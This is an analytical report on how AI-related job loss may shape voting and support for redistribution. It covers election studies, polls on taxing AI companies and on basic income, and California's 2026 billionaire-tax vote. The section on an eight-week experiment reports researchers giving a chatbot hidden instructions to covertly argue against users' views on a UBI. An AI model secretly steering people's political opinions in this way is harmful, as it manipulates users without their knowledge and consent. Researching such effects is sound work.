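This result is the reverse of the one for robots, but Antoniades and colleagues looked at jobs that AI created, whereas Frey and colleagues looked at machines that took jobs away. We can therefore learn very little from the AI study about how someone votes after losing a job to AI. If Antoniades and colleagues are right that voters were rewarding the president's party for prosperity, an AI hiring boom before the 2028 election would help the Republicans.

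The effect on voting is also suspiciously large, given that one standard deviation is only about one job advertisement in a thousand. Antoniades and colleagues accounted for robots, imports and the pandemic, but counties that attract AI jobs may have become more Democratic for other reasons.

European studies contradict each other more directly. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* found that workers exposed to AI wanted less redistribution and were less likely to support the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. But *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?*, which uses European Social Survey data from 26 countries, found that exposure to AI was associated with greater support for the radical right.

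The studies may disagree partly because they defined exposure differently. The second measured it by comparing the tasks in each occupation with the abilities described in AI patents. Its surveys ran from about 2016 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out, so hardly any respondents could have been reacting to chatbots. They may have been reacting to older software, or their occupations may have leaned right for some other reason.

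Britain could provide a better test. In *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, Inglese (2025) set out to use a survey that questioned voters repeatedly between 2017 and 2024, and monthly data on job vacancies by occupation. Inglese hypothesised that workers whose job prospects were threatened by AI would come to see society as less fair, move left, want more redistribution and support parties outside the mainstream. Antoniades and colleagues cite this research as a sign that AI may be moving young people's views left. However, a change in views may not change how people vote, and the survey ended before most of the effects on young workers' hiring had appeared.

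These findings could all be accurate if people's reactions depend on whether AI helps or hurts them. So far it has helped many of those who use it most. Experienced professionals have not yet lost their jobs to AI in large numbers, so none of the studies covers such a group.

### Would educated losers behave differently?

A laid-off lawyer would probably vote differently from a laid-off welder. Graduates are much less likely than non-graduates to vote for the radical right, and many of them live in diverse cities and dislike its views on immigration. If they wanted to vote against the establishment, a left-wing populist would be a more natural choice. Many already vote for left-leaning parties, so they could demand more redistribution without changing sides.

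The status explanation, by contrast, suggests that AI could push some professionals, such as accountants, toward the radical right, as loss of status seems to have pushed factory workers. Professionals spend years earning a title that other people respect, and they might resent losing it at least as much as a machine operator would. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. White-collar workers were about as likely as blue-collar workers to value their jobs for reasons other than money. The link between expecting AI to damage one's industry and being pessimistic about politics was stronger among people with such motives, although a survey like this can't show which attitude came first.

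Young graduates who never got a first job don't fit Kurer's description, because they have no position to defend. They have lost a job they expected to have. A status backlash is more likely among older workers in the same fields, who still have jobs but may find that AI makes their expertise less impressive and less scarce.

In the United States, geography could reduce the effect of educated voters' anger. Robots were common in Michigan, which Trump won by fewer than 11,000 votes. A hundred thousand extra Democratic votes in Manhattan or San Francisco would not change who wins New York or California in a presidential election. They could change who wins a Democratic primary, and a party that nominates candidates who favor a wealth tax makes that tax more viable. Some competitive states are also exposed. Muro and colleagues place Arizona and Georgia among the 15 most exposed states, with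 Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in the middle and Nevada last.

AI companies are also run by household names such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Few voters who lost a factory job could have named Fanuc or KUKA, two of the largest makers of industrial robots, let alone the people who ran them. Wooldridge (2026) argues in an opinion column, *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, that technology executives have made themselves targets by getting extremely rich and by warning that their products will cause upheaval while continuing to build them. If workers blamed immigrants partly because nobody had offered them a better culprit, they could come to blame well-known billionaires instead.

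This is still conjecture. None of the voting studies tests whether a visible owner changes whom people blame, and most voters rejected the Populists in the 1890s even though the railroad magnates were just as visible. A left-wing party might have an opening for now, because radical-right politicians mostly describe AI as an opportunity, according to *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of speeches in 33 parliaments. But right-wing populists could change their position quickly if attacking AI companies became popular. They could also attack owners and immigrants together, for example by accusing technology companies of replacing citizens with both software and foreign workers.

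## What polls and survey experiments find about demand for redistribution

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In several 2026 polls, majorities supported taxing AI companies to pay for a UBI, or making the companies give half their shares to the public. But few voters name AI as a top issue, and voters prefer public jobs and training to a UBI. Experiments suggest that telling people about automation does little to increase their support for redistribution.

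### Who expects AI to take jobs

In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the US over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent expected "fewer jobs," up from 64 percent in August 2024, and only 5 percent expected more. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March about AI's effect on job opportunities, 70 percent expected a decrease. The finding seems fairly solid because the two polls worded the question differently and got almost the same result.

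The share of people under 30 who expect fewer jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026). Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among the young.

Worry about AI is unusually even across the parties. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said this in a June 2025 Pew survey. In earlier years, Republicans were more worried than Democrats.

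Higher-paid workers are more hopeful about AI. In a poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative, four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19 percent of those earning under $50,000, Semafor reported. This is a problem for the theory that frightened professionals will join a coalition for social insurance, since many of them still expect to benefit from AI.

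### Majorities for taxing and owning AI companies

The most radical proposal polls surprisingly well. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults in June, 69 percent supported legislation requiring AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 82 percent among Democrats, 77 percent among independents and 59 percent among Republicans. The question essentially described Bernie Sanders's bill without naming him.

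Groups with opposing politics have also found majority support for a UBI funded by technology companies. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found that 59 percent of voters supported the idea in July 2026. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and the pollster Rasmussen found 62 percent support overall and 60 percent among conservatives, according to an opinion piece in The Western Journal that calls such policies troubling. Heartland presumably didn't want this result, so pollster bias in favor of a UBI is unlikely to explain it.

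Earlier polls were less favorable. In a 2018 poll by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48 percent supported a UBI for workers who lose their jobs to AI and 52 percent opposed it. Support was 65 percent among Democrats and 28 percent among Republicans, according to SciPol's *Gallup poll*. In 2020, Pew Research Center's *More Americans oppose than favor the government providing a universal basic income* reported that 54 percent opposed a payment to all adult citizens and 45 percent supported it.

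These numbers don't establish a trend, because in the newer questions someone other than the respondent would pay. Who pays made a large difference in Gallup's 2018 survey, where fewer than half of UBI supporters were willing to pay higher taxes for it themselves, but about 80 percent wanted companies that benefit from AI to pay more.

The newer questions also describe a policy that may not be possible, since even half of the AI industry would fund only a small part of a $1,000-a-month UBI. A voter who supports a UBI funded by technology companies may therefore be supporting either a very small UBI or a large one she would have to help pay for. The polls don't measure which she would accept.

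### Adding a price or another choice

A small cost can reduce support for a proposal. In a Politico poll, 37 percent of respondents supported a new data center in their area and 28 percent opposed it. Support fell to 23 percent if the data center would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Support for a UBI might hold up better because people would receive a check, whereas a data center offers most neighbors little in return. But opponents of a UBI could cite a cost much larger than $5 a month.

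The format of a question matters too. When a pollster asks about five ideas one by one, a person who mildly likes them can say yes to all five. Earlier in June, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) instead gave 1,000 adults a list of seven responses to AI and asked them to check every one they would ask policymakers to adopt. A tax on AI companies and data centers to fund a dividend for all Americans came first, but only 39.9 percent checked it. Free retraining got 37.3 percent and easier access to unemployment benefits got 36.3 percent. The margin of error was 3.1 points, so the dividend's lead could be due to chance.

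| Proposal | Support | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Tax AI companies to fund job training | 74% | Data for Progress, 2026 |
| Tax AI companies to fund job creation | 74% | Data for Progress, 2026 |
| Tax AI companies to expand unemployment insurance | 70% | Data for Progress, 2026 |
| Move half of AI companies' stock to a public fund | 69% | Verasight, 2026 |
| Tax technology companies to fund a UBI for every American | 62% | Heartland and Rasmussen, 2026 |
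| Tax AI companies to fund a UBI | 59% | Data for Progress, 2026 |
| UBI for workers who lose jobs to AI | 48% | Gallup and Northeastern, 2018 |
| UBI for all adult citizens | 45% | Pew, 2020 |
| Tax AI companies and data centers to fund a dividend, checked on a list | 40% | Verasight, 2026 |

Data for Progress's four questions are the fairest comparison in the table, because the source of the money is the same and only the use changes. Training and job creation each beat a UBI by 15 points. Working-class voters seem to have similar priorities. In Justice Research Group's June survey of about 2,500 working-class voters, 84 percent supported free training or education for workers displaced by AI, as Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports. According to The New Republic, the survey defined the working class partly by whether people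 had savings or other security to fall back on, so even people with little to live on after a layoff strongly supported retraining.

Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. When asked who should own the machines, they most often said that every citizen should have an equal share, according to Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Yet they preferred a government job guarantee to a UBI. People who had voted Democratic in both 2020 and 2024 leaned more toward a UBI, while Trump voters, swing voters and nonvoters preferred guaranteed jobs.

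That preference is remarkable because the question had just described a world with almost no work left. Americans had the same preference in Gallup's 1968 poll. In open-ended answers to Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, those who brought up a UBI were mostly younger voters and Democrats.

In another Blue Rose poll, 58 percent agreed that the government's top priority should be new jobs and basic needs such as health care for displaced workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, according to the Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*. Many Americans are comfortable taking money from AI companies but would rather the government spend it on something other than unconditional cash. Greg Casar's jobs bill is closer to what this majority wants than any UBI is.

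### How much voters care

AI is a low priority for most voters. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked, "which would you say is the biggest issue facing the country today?" and then asked for the second biggest. Only 4 percent named AI as either one.

| Issue | Biggest | Biggest or second biggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 29% | 46% |
| Political corruption | 14% | 29% |
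| Jobs and the economy | 10% | 23% |
| Health care | 4% | 13% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1% | 4% |
| Taxes | 1% | 4% |

Suppose that 69 percent of voters who rank AI among their top two issues support a public stake in AI companies, the same share as among other voters. Fewer than 3 percent of all voters would then both support the stake and rank AI that highly. A senator who voted against it would disappoint a majority but might lose very few votes.

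The ranking had not changed much by the November midterms. An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In an election-day poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

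Senior congressional staff, who help decide which bills get a politician's time, expect voters to care far more about the cost of living than about AI. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93 percent of them picked inflation and the cost of living as one of the three issues that would matter most to voters, 37 percent picked health care and 6 percent picked AI or data centers.

Redistribution could still win support even if voters rank AI low and few think of it as a separate issue. Only one in four Americans feels confident about their financial future, according to Blue Rose Research (2026), and a politician could offer an AI dividend as help with rent and groceries. If layoffs began, much of the worry about AI would also be counted under "jobs and the economy", because a laid-off programmer might well choose that answer.

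### Telling people about automation

Polls can't show whether greater awareness of automation would increase demand for redistribution, because people who worry about automation differ from other people in many ways. Experiments can avoid this problem by giving information about automation to a randomly chosen group and comparing its answers with everyone else's.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments on American workers and reported them in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). The information convinced people that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. This result counts against the idea that workers would demand redistribution, or stop blaming immigrants and imports, if they were told about automation.

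Zhang showed that information alone was too weak to change policy preferences, but we can't infer from this null result how a layoff would affect them. Reading a few paragraphs about automation is very different from losing a job, and a person can believe that robots threaten American workers in general without feeling personally at risk.

*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), by Aina Gallego and her co-authors, found that most workers surveyed in Spain thought new technology was good for their workplace, but that a worried minority wanted to slow technological change. Neither the survey's correlations nor its experiment gave much sign that the worried workers wanted more compensation, such as benefits for people who lose their jobs.

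American polls show a similar pattern. In Verasight's larger June survey, 89 percent wanted AI companies to publish the results of safety tests, and 81 percent wanted the government to be able to block a risky system. Support for the public stake was much lower. Safety rules also address other dangers and don't appear to cost the respondent anything, so this is only indirect evidence about jobs. But a politician who wants to respond to fear of AI can choose regulation, which divides the parties much less. Among Democrats, 83 percent supported the power to block a system, as did 80 percent of Republicans.

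How politicians describe automation may matter more than the facts they provide. Karen Jeffrey's *Automation and the Future of Work* (2021) found experimentally that rhetoric shaped which policies people preferred in response to automation. This is easy to reconcile with Zhang's result, because politicians usually assign blame and propose a government response in their speeches, and a forecast of job losses includes neither. Jeffrey's finding also fits Scheve and Stasavage's emphasis on state favoritism.

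All three studies predate ChatGPT, so their respondents had probably never used a machine that could do much of an office job, but many Americans now have.

### What people want from work

Surveys can at least measure how people feel now that they have used AI. In a four-country study, Jacobs linked political pessimism to people's reasons for working and also asked what it would take for them to stop working. The polling organization More in Common surveyed about 2,000 adults in each of the four countries in June and July 2026.

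Jacobs sorted 6,224 workers into four groups by what they rated most important in a job. A third valued purpose, learning or contributing to society above all. Another 26 percent cared most about pay and benefits, 23 percent about the company of other people, and 17 percent about status. Nearly a third of the workers rated two or three reasons equally. Jacobs assigned them to whichever of those reasons fewer people rated so highly, so the boundaries between groups are somewhat arbitrary. Priorities differed widely between countries, with 38 percent of American workers putting pay first, twice the Danish share.

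The survey measured perceived threat by asking respondents how likely AI was to replace their own job within ten years. Thirty-seven percent of workers thought this was at least somewhat likely, including 40 percent of white-collar workers and 29 percent of manual and service workers, the reverse of the usual pattern with factory machines.

Only the British part of the survey measured support for redistribution, using four questions about redistribution and corporate power. Jacobs reports the results in standard deviations. A shift of 0.14 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of British opinion to the left of about 56 percent of people, a noticeable but small change. The table shows how far workers' views moved to the left with each one-standard-deviation increase in worry.

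| What the worker values most | Would refuse to quit for 120% of salary (all four countries) | Shift left with fear for own job (Britain) | Shift left with expected harm to industry's jobs (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 14% | 0.02, not significant | 0.13 |
| Purpose | 23% | 0.06, not significant | 0.14 |
| Community | 17% | 0.12 | 0.07, not significant |
| Status | 17% | 0.14, borderline | 0.10, not significant |

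Different groups stand out depending on which kind of worry Jacobs used. The pattern may be real, but it could also be noise, since the British analysis includes only about 1,500 people and the differences between the groups' shifts are not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that British workers who worry about AI are slightly further to the left, whatever they value about work. The worry may not have caused their views, since people on the left may be more inclined to expect AI to harm workers.

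The difference between occupations is more relevant to a future coalition. Among British white-collar workers, a one-standard-deviation increase in fear for their own job was associated with views about 0.14 standard deviations further left, but there was no clear relationship among manual and service workers. Across the four countries, expecting AI to harm one's industry was not associated with more support for right-wing or populist parties in any of the four groups. Workers who valued purpose or status were less likely to support those parties if they expected harm. This is the opposite of what studies of industrial robots found, though most of these workers are imagining a loss that hasn't happened.

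Jacobs also asked workers whether they would quit in exchange for a guaranteed income. The offers started at 60 percent of their salary and rose in steps to 120 percent. A slight majority would quit for 80 percent, and about three-quarters would for their full salary. One in five refused every offer. Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them would accept less, by 2 to 4 percentage points of salary for each standard deviation increase in worry.

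These offers are far more generous than any UBI politicians are discussing. For someone who earns $60,000, the lowest offer is worth $36,000 a year, three times as much as a UBI of $1,000 a month. The responses therefore don't show that most workers would happily trade their jobs for a realistic UBI.

The answers may not predict behavior very well either. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of lottery winners and finds that the vast majority keep working, even after large wins. Many prizes are too small to replace a lifetime's salary, but the finding suggests that people may value their jobs more than they tell pollsters. The paper also cites an American poll in which 67 percent agreed that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. That belief helps explain why a job guarantee is more popular than a UBI, and why a UBI large enough to live on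 might still leave some recipients angry at the companies that replaced them.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

People's views on a UBI seem easy to change, at least for a few minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly split the participants into three groups. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of a UBI whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end of the study one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

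Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation with open persuasion moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also converted the answers into a hypothetical vote on a UBI of $1,500 a month, counting support as yes and neutral answers as no. By that measure, the hidden campaign moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

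The hidden campaign's weak result is poor evidence that people hold firm opinions about a UBI, because most participants hardly encountered the argument. The chatbot mentioned a UBI in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When a UBI did come up, the chatbot typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open argument.

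The 21-point shift is better evidence, and it suggests that people's convictions about a UBI are weak. Velez and colleagues chose the policy partly because they expected this. Politicians have said little about a UBI, so most people have had no reason to form a settled opinion on it or to connect it with their party.

A real campaign is unlikely to move 21 percent of voters. The researchers measured the shift immediately after the conversation, when some people may have been giving the answer they thought the chatbot wanted. In a side experiment on social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations had shrunk to 0.101 three weeks later. Voters in a campaign also hear from both sides, and few would sit through a long argument about a UBI without being paid.

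The open argument moved people who had favored a UBI by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. Velez and colleagues compared the two groups after seeing the data, so the gap needs confirmation. If the gap is real, a well-funded opposition campaign could defeat a UBI that had a comfortable lead in the polls, even if supporters spent just as much.

### Why votes could differ from poll answers

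Polls measure support for a proposal before anyone has attacked it. To test one part of a real campaign, Verasight told a random half of its respondents that the public stake was Sanders's idea. Overall support was 64 percent in that group and 69 percent in the other, a gap small enough to be chance. Among Republicans, support was 48 percent rather than 59, a gap that is harder to dismiss, although it rests on only a few hundred people. Respondents had not yet heard that the stake might reduce the value of their retirement accounts or fail in court.

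The proposal would probably also lose some support in an actual vote, because it was most popular among adults under 30, 81 percent of whom favored it, and young people vote less often than older people.

On the other hand, 51 percent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) in July that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the same survey, 37 percent sided with Democrats on the economy and 36 percent with Republicans, according to *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (Butler, 2026). People often adopt the position of a leader they already trust, so if a Republican president endorsed a public stake in AI companies, support among Republicans could rise well above 59 percent, though some Democrats might then turn against it.

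Current polls could also understate demand because unemployment is low. Most respondents are guessing how they would feel about a layoff, and many of them would experience one in a bad recession. People would also have less patience with retraining if there were no jobs to train for.

Polls also cannot measure the loyalty that a program creates once people start receiving money. That loyalty protected Alaska's dividend but not the short-lived expanded child tax credit. If an AI dividend passed narrowly, its survival might depend on how many payments went out before the next election.

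## What voters decided on wealth taxes, basic income and data centers

In November 2026, Californians narrowly rejected a one-time tax on billionaires' wealth and banned the state from taxing financial assets in the future. On the same day, voters in California, Washington and Colorado supported higher taxes on high incomes, and nearly every town that voted on data centers sided against the industry. Basic income has done much worse in real votes than in polls, losing by wide margins in Switzerland, Oregon and Hamburg.

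### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have taken 5 percent of the net worth of every billionaire who lived in California on January 1, 2026, with payment due in 2027, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). Someone worth $2 billion would have owed $100 million. The state had a little over 200 billionaires. The economists Jasper Boll, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated their combined wealth at $2.3 trillion by mid-2026, according to Croucher's *California’s Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* (2026).

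SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, a union of health-care workers, sponsored the tax. The union projected that it would raise about $100 billion, the amount it expected California to lose in federal health-care funding over five years. Ninety percent of the revenue would have gone to health care and the rest to schools, food aid and administrative costs.

The union chose a residency date ten months before the vote so that nobody could escape the tax by moving after it passed. The Google co-founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page began leaving the state before that date, and Brin bought a $42 million house on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe. Mark Zuckerberg committed to stay for eight years in exchange for Meta shares he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company.

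Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax from the start and tried to keep it off the ballot. In June the union offered to drop it in return for a 2 percent tax passed by the legislature. On $2.3 trillion of wealth, that would have raised $46 billion if no one avoided it, compared with $115 billion at 5 percent. Newsom's office replied that the tax was still fundamentally flawed, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins* (2026), and the talks collapsed. Newsom, who may run for president in 2028, prefers a federal minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million because they couldn't avoid it by moving to Nevada.

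The count in early December showed 6.82 million votes against Proposition 40 and 6.28 million for it, or 52.1 percent to 47.9 percent. Many news reports give the result as 53 to 47 because the margin was wider when the Associated Press called the race on November 9. CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026) lists December 11 as the secretary of state's deadline to certify the results, but the outcome is not in doubt. The tax would have passed if about 271,000 of the 13.1 million voters had switched from no to yes.

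Age divided voters more than income did. Most voters under 30 supported the tax, and roughly seven in ten of those 65 and over opposed it, according to the AP Voter Poll figures in ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). About half of voters with household incomes under $100,000 supported it, compared with about four in ten of those with higher incomes. Meltzer and Richard's median-voter theory would predict overwhelming support in both income groups, since almost none of them would have paid the tax. One voter near Sacramento told the Associated Press that he would like billionaires to have less money but didn't think the tax would work.

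### The connection with AI

Proposition 40 would have taxed billionaires however they had made their money and paid for health care rather than for workers replaced by AI. The campaigns argued mainly about hospitals, the state budget and retirement savings, so the measure was not a vote on AI.

AI made the tax more tempting, as the boom in AI shares helped California billionaires' fortunes grow 144 percent between 2023 and 2025. Brin, Page, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang together hold nearly $1 trillion, about 40 percent of the billionaires' total. The result is fairly good evidence of how voters respond to a tax on fortunes that AI has enlarged, but it offers very little evidence of how they would respond after large layoffs, because there hadn't been any.

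### What the campaign cost

News reports give several totals for the money spent against Proposition 40, because they count different things.

- The main opposition committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Brin. Backus (2026) puts his share at $102 million in *California Prop 40 results*.
- Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the tax, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*.
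- The whole effort, including rival ballot measures, cost nearly $400 million, according to Kiernan (2026), in *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*.
- Billionaires gave $159 million to support one of those rival measures, Proposition 42, as Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*.

These figures overlap, so adding them would count much of the money more than once. The total seems to be about $378 million to $400 million. That is a large part of the nearly $1 billion that campaigns spent on the state's 14 propositions, a record for state ballot measures, according to the Ceres Courier's *How the state voted on 14 propositions*.

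Opponents of the tax outspent supporters by more than ten to one. If opponents spent $378 million, they spent about $55 per vote against the tax, while supporters spent at most $6 per vote in favor.

The campaign still cost little compared with the tax. If the tax would have raised $100 billion, spending $378 million was worthwhile for billionaires as a group if it reduced the chance of passage by just 0.4 percentage points. Croucher describes a "Billionaires Paradox" in which wealthier billionaires give a state more to tax but can also spend more to prevent the tax. Growing AI fortunes increase both the wealth a state could tax and the money available to oppose taxing it.

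### The ban on future wealth taxes

The donors also paid to put two rival measures on the ballot, both written to conflict with the tax. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst said that even if a majority voted for the billionaire tax, it might not survive in court if one of the rival measures received more "yes" votes. Voters rejected Proposition 41, which would have required audits of new special taxes and barred the state from collecting new taxes exempt from its spending limit. But they passed Proposition 42 by 51.2 percent to 48.8 percent.

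Proposition 42 received 6.64 million "yes" votes. Proposition 40 would have needed 50.7 percent of the vote, rather than a bare majority, to beat that number. The higher threshold did not affect the outcome, but in a closer race it could have let a court cancel a tax that voters had just approved.

Proposition 42 amends California's constitution to ban new state taxes on personal property such as shares, business holdings and intellectual property. It also bans most retroactive taxes, so billionaires would have time to leave before a future wealth tax applied, even if voters repealed the rest of the ban. The measure doesn't bind Congress. California should still be able to tax dividends and capital gains, because the measure concerns what people own rather than what they earn.

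The legislature can't override the ban, which rules out the route the union's 2 percent compromise would have taken. Democratic legislators who disliked the details of Proposition 40 can no longer pass a wealth tax they prefer. The union says it plans to return to the ballot in 2028. It could probably propose repealing the ban and creating a tax in a single initiative, which would need only a simple majority.

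Supporters sold Proposition 42 as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. Firefighters' unions, police unions and Newsom backed it. Kiernan reports that opponents of the billionaire tax also called it a step toward taxing ordinary people's retirement savings, and that the union had spent most of its money collecting signatures and had little left to respond. The tax would have applied to about 200 people, but the argument worked well enough in a country where most families own some stock.

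Wesley Hussey, a political scientist at California State University, Sacramento, doubts that supporters will soon see an electorate as favorable as this one, since 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. That may be too pessimistic, because presidential elections draw more young voters, the group most in favor of the tax, and supporters need to gain only a little over two percentage points.

### The taxes on high incomes that won

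Californians did vote to tax the rich in another way, passing Proposition 3 by 60.9 percent to 39.1 percent. It makes permanent the higher income tax rates on individuals earning more than about $371,000, roughly the top 2 percent. The money goes to schools and community colleges. At least 1.6 million people who voted for Proposition 3 did not vote for the billionaire tax.

The state already had years of experience with these rates, which voters first approved in 2012 and extended in 2016. The rates were not due to expire until 2031, so Proposition 3 did not immediately raise anyone's tax bill.

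In March 2026, the legislature of Washington State, which had no general income tax, passed a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million. A household earning $1.5 million will owe $49,500 a year. The tax takes effect in 2028, and supporters expect it to raise at least $3.5 billion annually. Conservative groups collected enough signatures to force a vote on repeal, but 58 percent of voters chose to keep the tax.

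Colorado voters decided by a narrower margin, 51.7 percent to 48.3 percent, to replace a flat income tax of 4.4 percent with rates from 3.7 percent to 8.4 percent. The highest rate applies to income above $1 million. People whose income falls entirely in the lowest bracket will pay less than before. Voters also rejected a rival measure that would have capped the rate at 4.4 percent. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on incomes above $1 million the same year.

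### Why the wealth tax lost

The obvious explanation is that voters prefer taxing income to taxing assets. Employers report salaries to the government every year, but someone has to estimate what a private company is worth, and its owner may have to sell part of it to pay the tax. Assets also sound more like something ordinary people have, which helps explain the advertisements about retirement accounts.

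But the difference in support between taxing income and taxing assets may be smaller than it appears. Proposition 3 continued an existing tax, and Washington's voters were deciding whether to repeal a law, so voters' caution about change would have helped the tax in both cases. Colorado was the only one of the three states where voters created a new tax, and that tax won only 3.8 percentage points more support than Proposition 40. However, Colorado is less Democratic than California, so the same tax might have done better in California.

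California's history is another reason for doubt. In 2022, voters there rejected an additional 1.75 percent tax on incomes above $2 million by 57.6 percent to 42.4 percent. That tax would have applied to a very small group of rich people, and it did worse than the wealth tax.

Fear that billionaires would leave probably had some effect on the vote. Economists disagreed about whether the state would gain any money from the tax. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford, estimated that the tax would raise only about $30 billion, partly because nearly 30 percent of the wealth had already left the state. After subtracting the future income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay, the paper estimated a net loss of $38.9 billion.

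The lost income tax in that calculation comes to nearly $69 billion. By Boll, Saez and Zucman's count, all of California's billionaires together pay about $3.2 billion in state income tax a year, so the loss would equal more than 21 years of their payments. The two sides evidently disagreed about how much billionaires pay now as well as how many would leave. Saez helped draft the measure, so he wasn't neutral either. The Legislative Analyst expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars and reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. At that rate, the losses would have taken decades to exceed the money raised.

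Evidence from Scandinavia suggests that wealth taxes cause some rich people to leave but do little damage to the economy. An October 2026 study that Croucher cites found that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent and investment by 0.07 percent. But leaving California is much easier than leaving Sweden. Washington's voters kept their tax even after the Starbucks founder Howard Schultz announced he was moving to Florida. Still, losing a few taxpayers matters more when four people own 40 percent of the wealth to be taxed.

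Money must have helped the opposition, but its effect was limited. The same donors backed Proposition 41, which lost by more than ten points, and Proposition 42 won only narrowly. The campaigns in Washington and Colorado spent far less, so the success of those states' taxes doesn't show whether an income tax could win against a $378 million opposition campaign.

Democratic voters also received conflicting advice. Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna campaigned for Proposition 40, and the state Democratic Party endorsed it. Newsom opposed it, as did Planned Parenthood, the California Medical Association and the state's largest teachers' union, which argued that a one-time tax wouldn't provide lasting funding. Newsom had also opposed the 2022 income tax, whose supporters received substantial funding from the ride-hailing company Lyft. In Washington, Governor Bob Ferguson supported and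 signed his state's tax.

The margin was so small that any of these factors could have been decisive, and the result doesn't show which one was. Newsom's opposition seems at least as important as the type of tax, because California voters rejected both an income tax and a wealth tax that he opposed. These are only two cases, and governors may prefer to oppose measures that already look likely to lose. But a radical proposal that divides the party most likely to support it has little room to lose other voters, even in a very Democratic state.

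### Why it is easier to block a data center

Opponents of AI infrastructure did much better that day. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures to restrict data center construction across 10 states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026). Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution rather than jobs lost to AI.

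These 41 places are not a fair sample of the country, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry, and towns that welcome data centers have little reason to hold a vote. In one national poll, more people supported a new data center in their area than opposed it, until the pollster mentioned higher energy bills. Still, voters in such different places rarely agree so consistently.

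Blocking a data center is politically much simpler than redistributing wealth. Residents know where it would go and can picture the noise and the power lines. They don't have to trust a government to collect a tax, value a company or pay out the money fairly. A majority in one town is enough, whereas a federal tax needs the approval of both houses of Congress, the president and probably the Supreme Court.

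Blocking a data center also keeps things as they are, so cautious voters who might reject a new tax can support it. Opposition to a data center unites people who agree on little else. A conservative farmer who wants to protect his well and a socialist who distrusts technology companies can both vote to block it, even if they disagree about who should get the companies' profits.

The companies also have less reason to fight local votes than California's billionaires had to fight the wealth tax. A developer that loses in one town can often build in another, so a single vote is rarely worth spending tens of millions of dollars on. The billionaires were facing a tax of perhaps $100 billion and had no second chance if they lost. If towns everywhere began refusing data centers, the industry would presumably spend much more on these votes.

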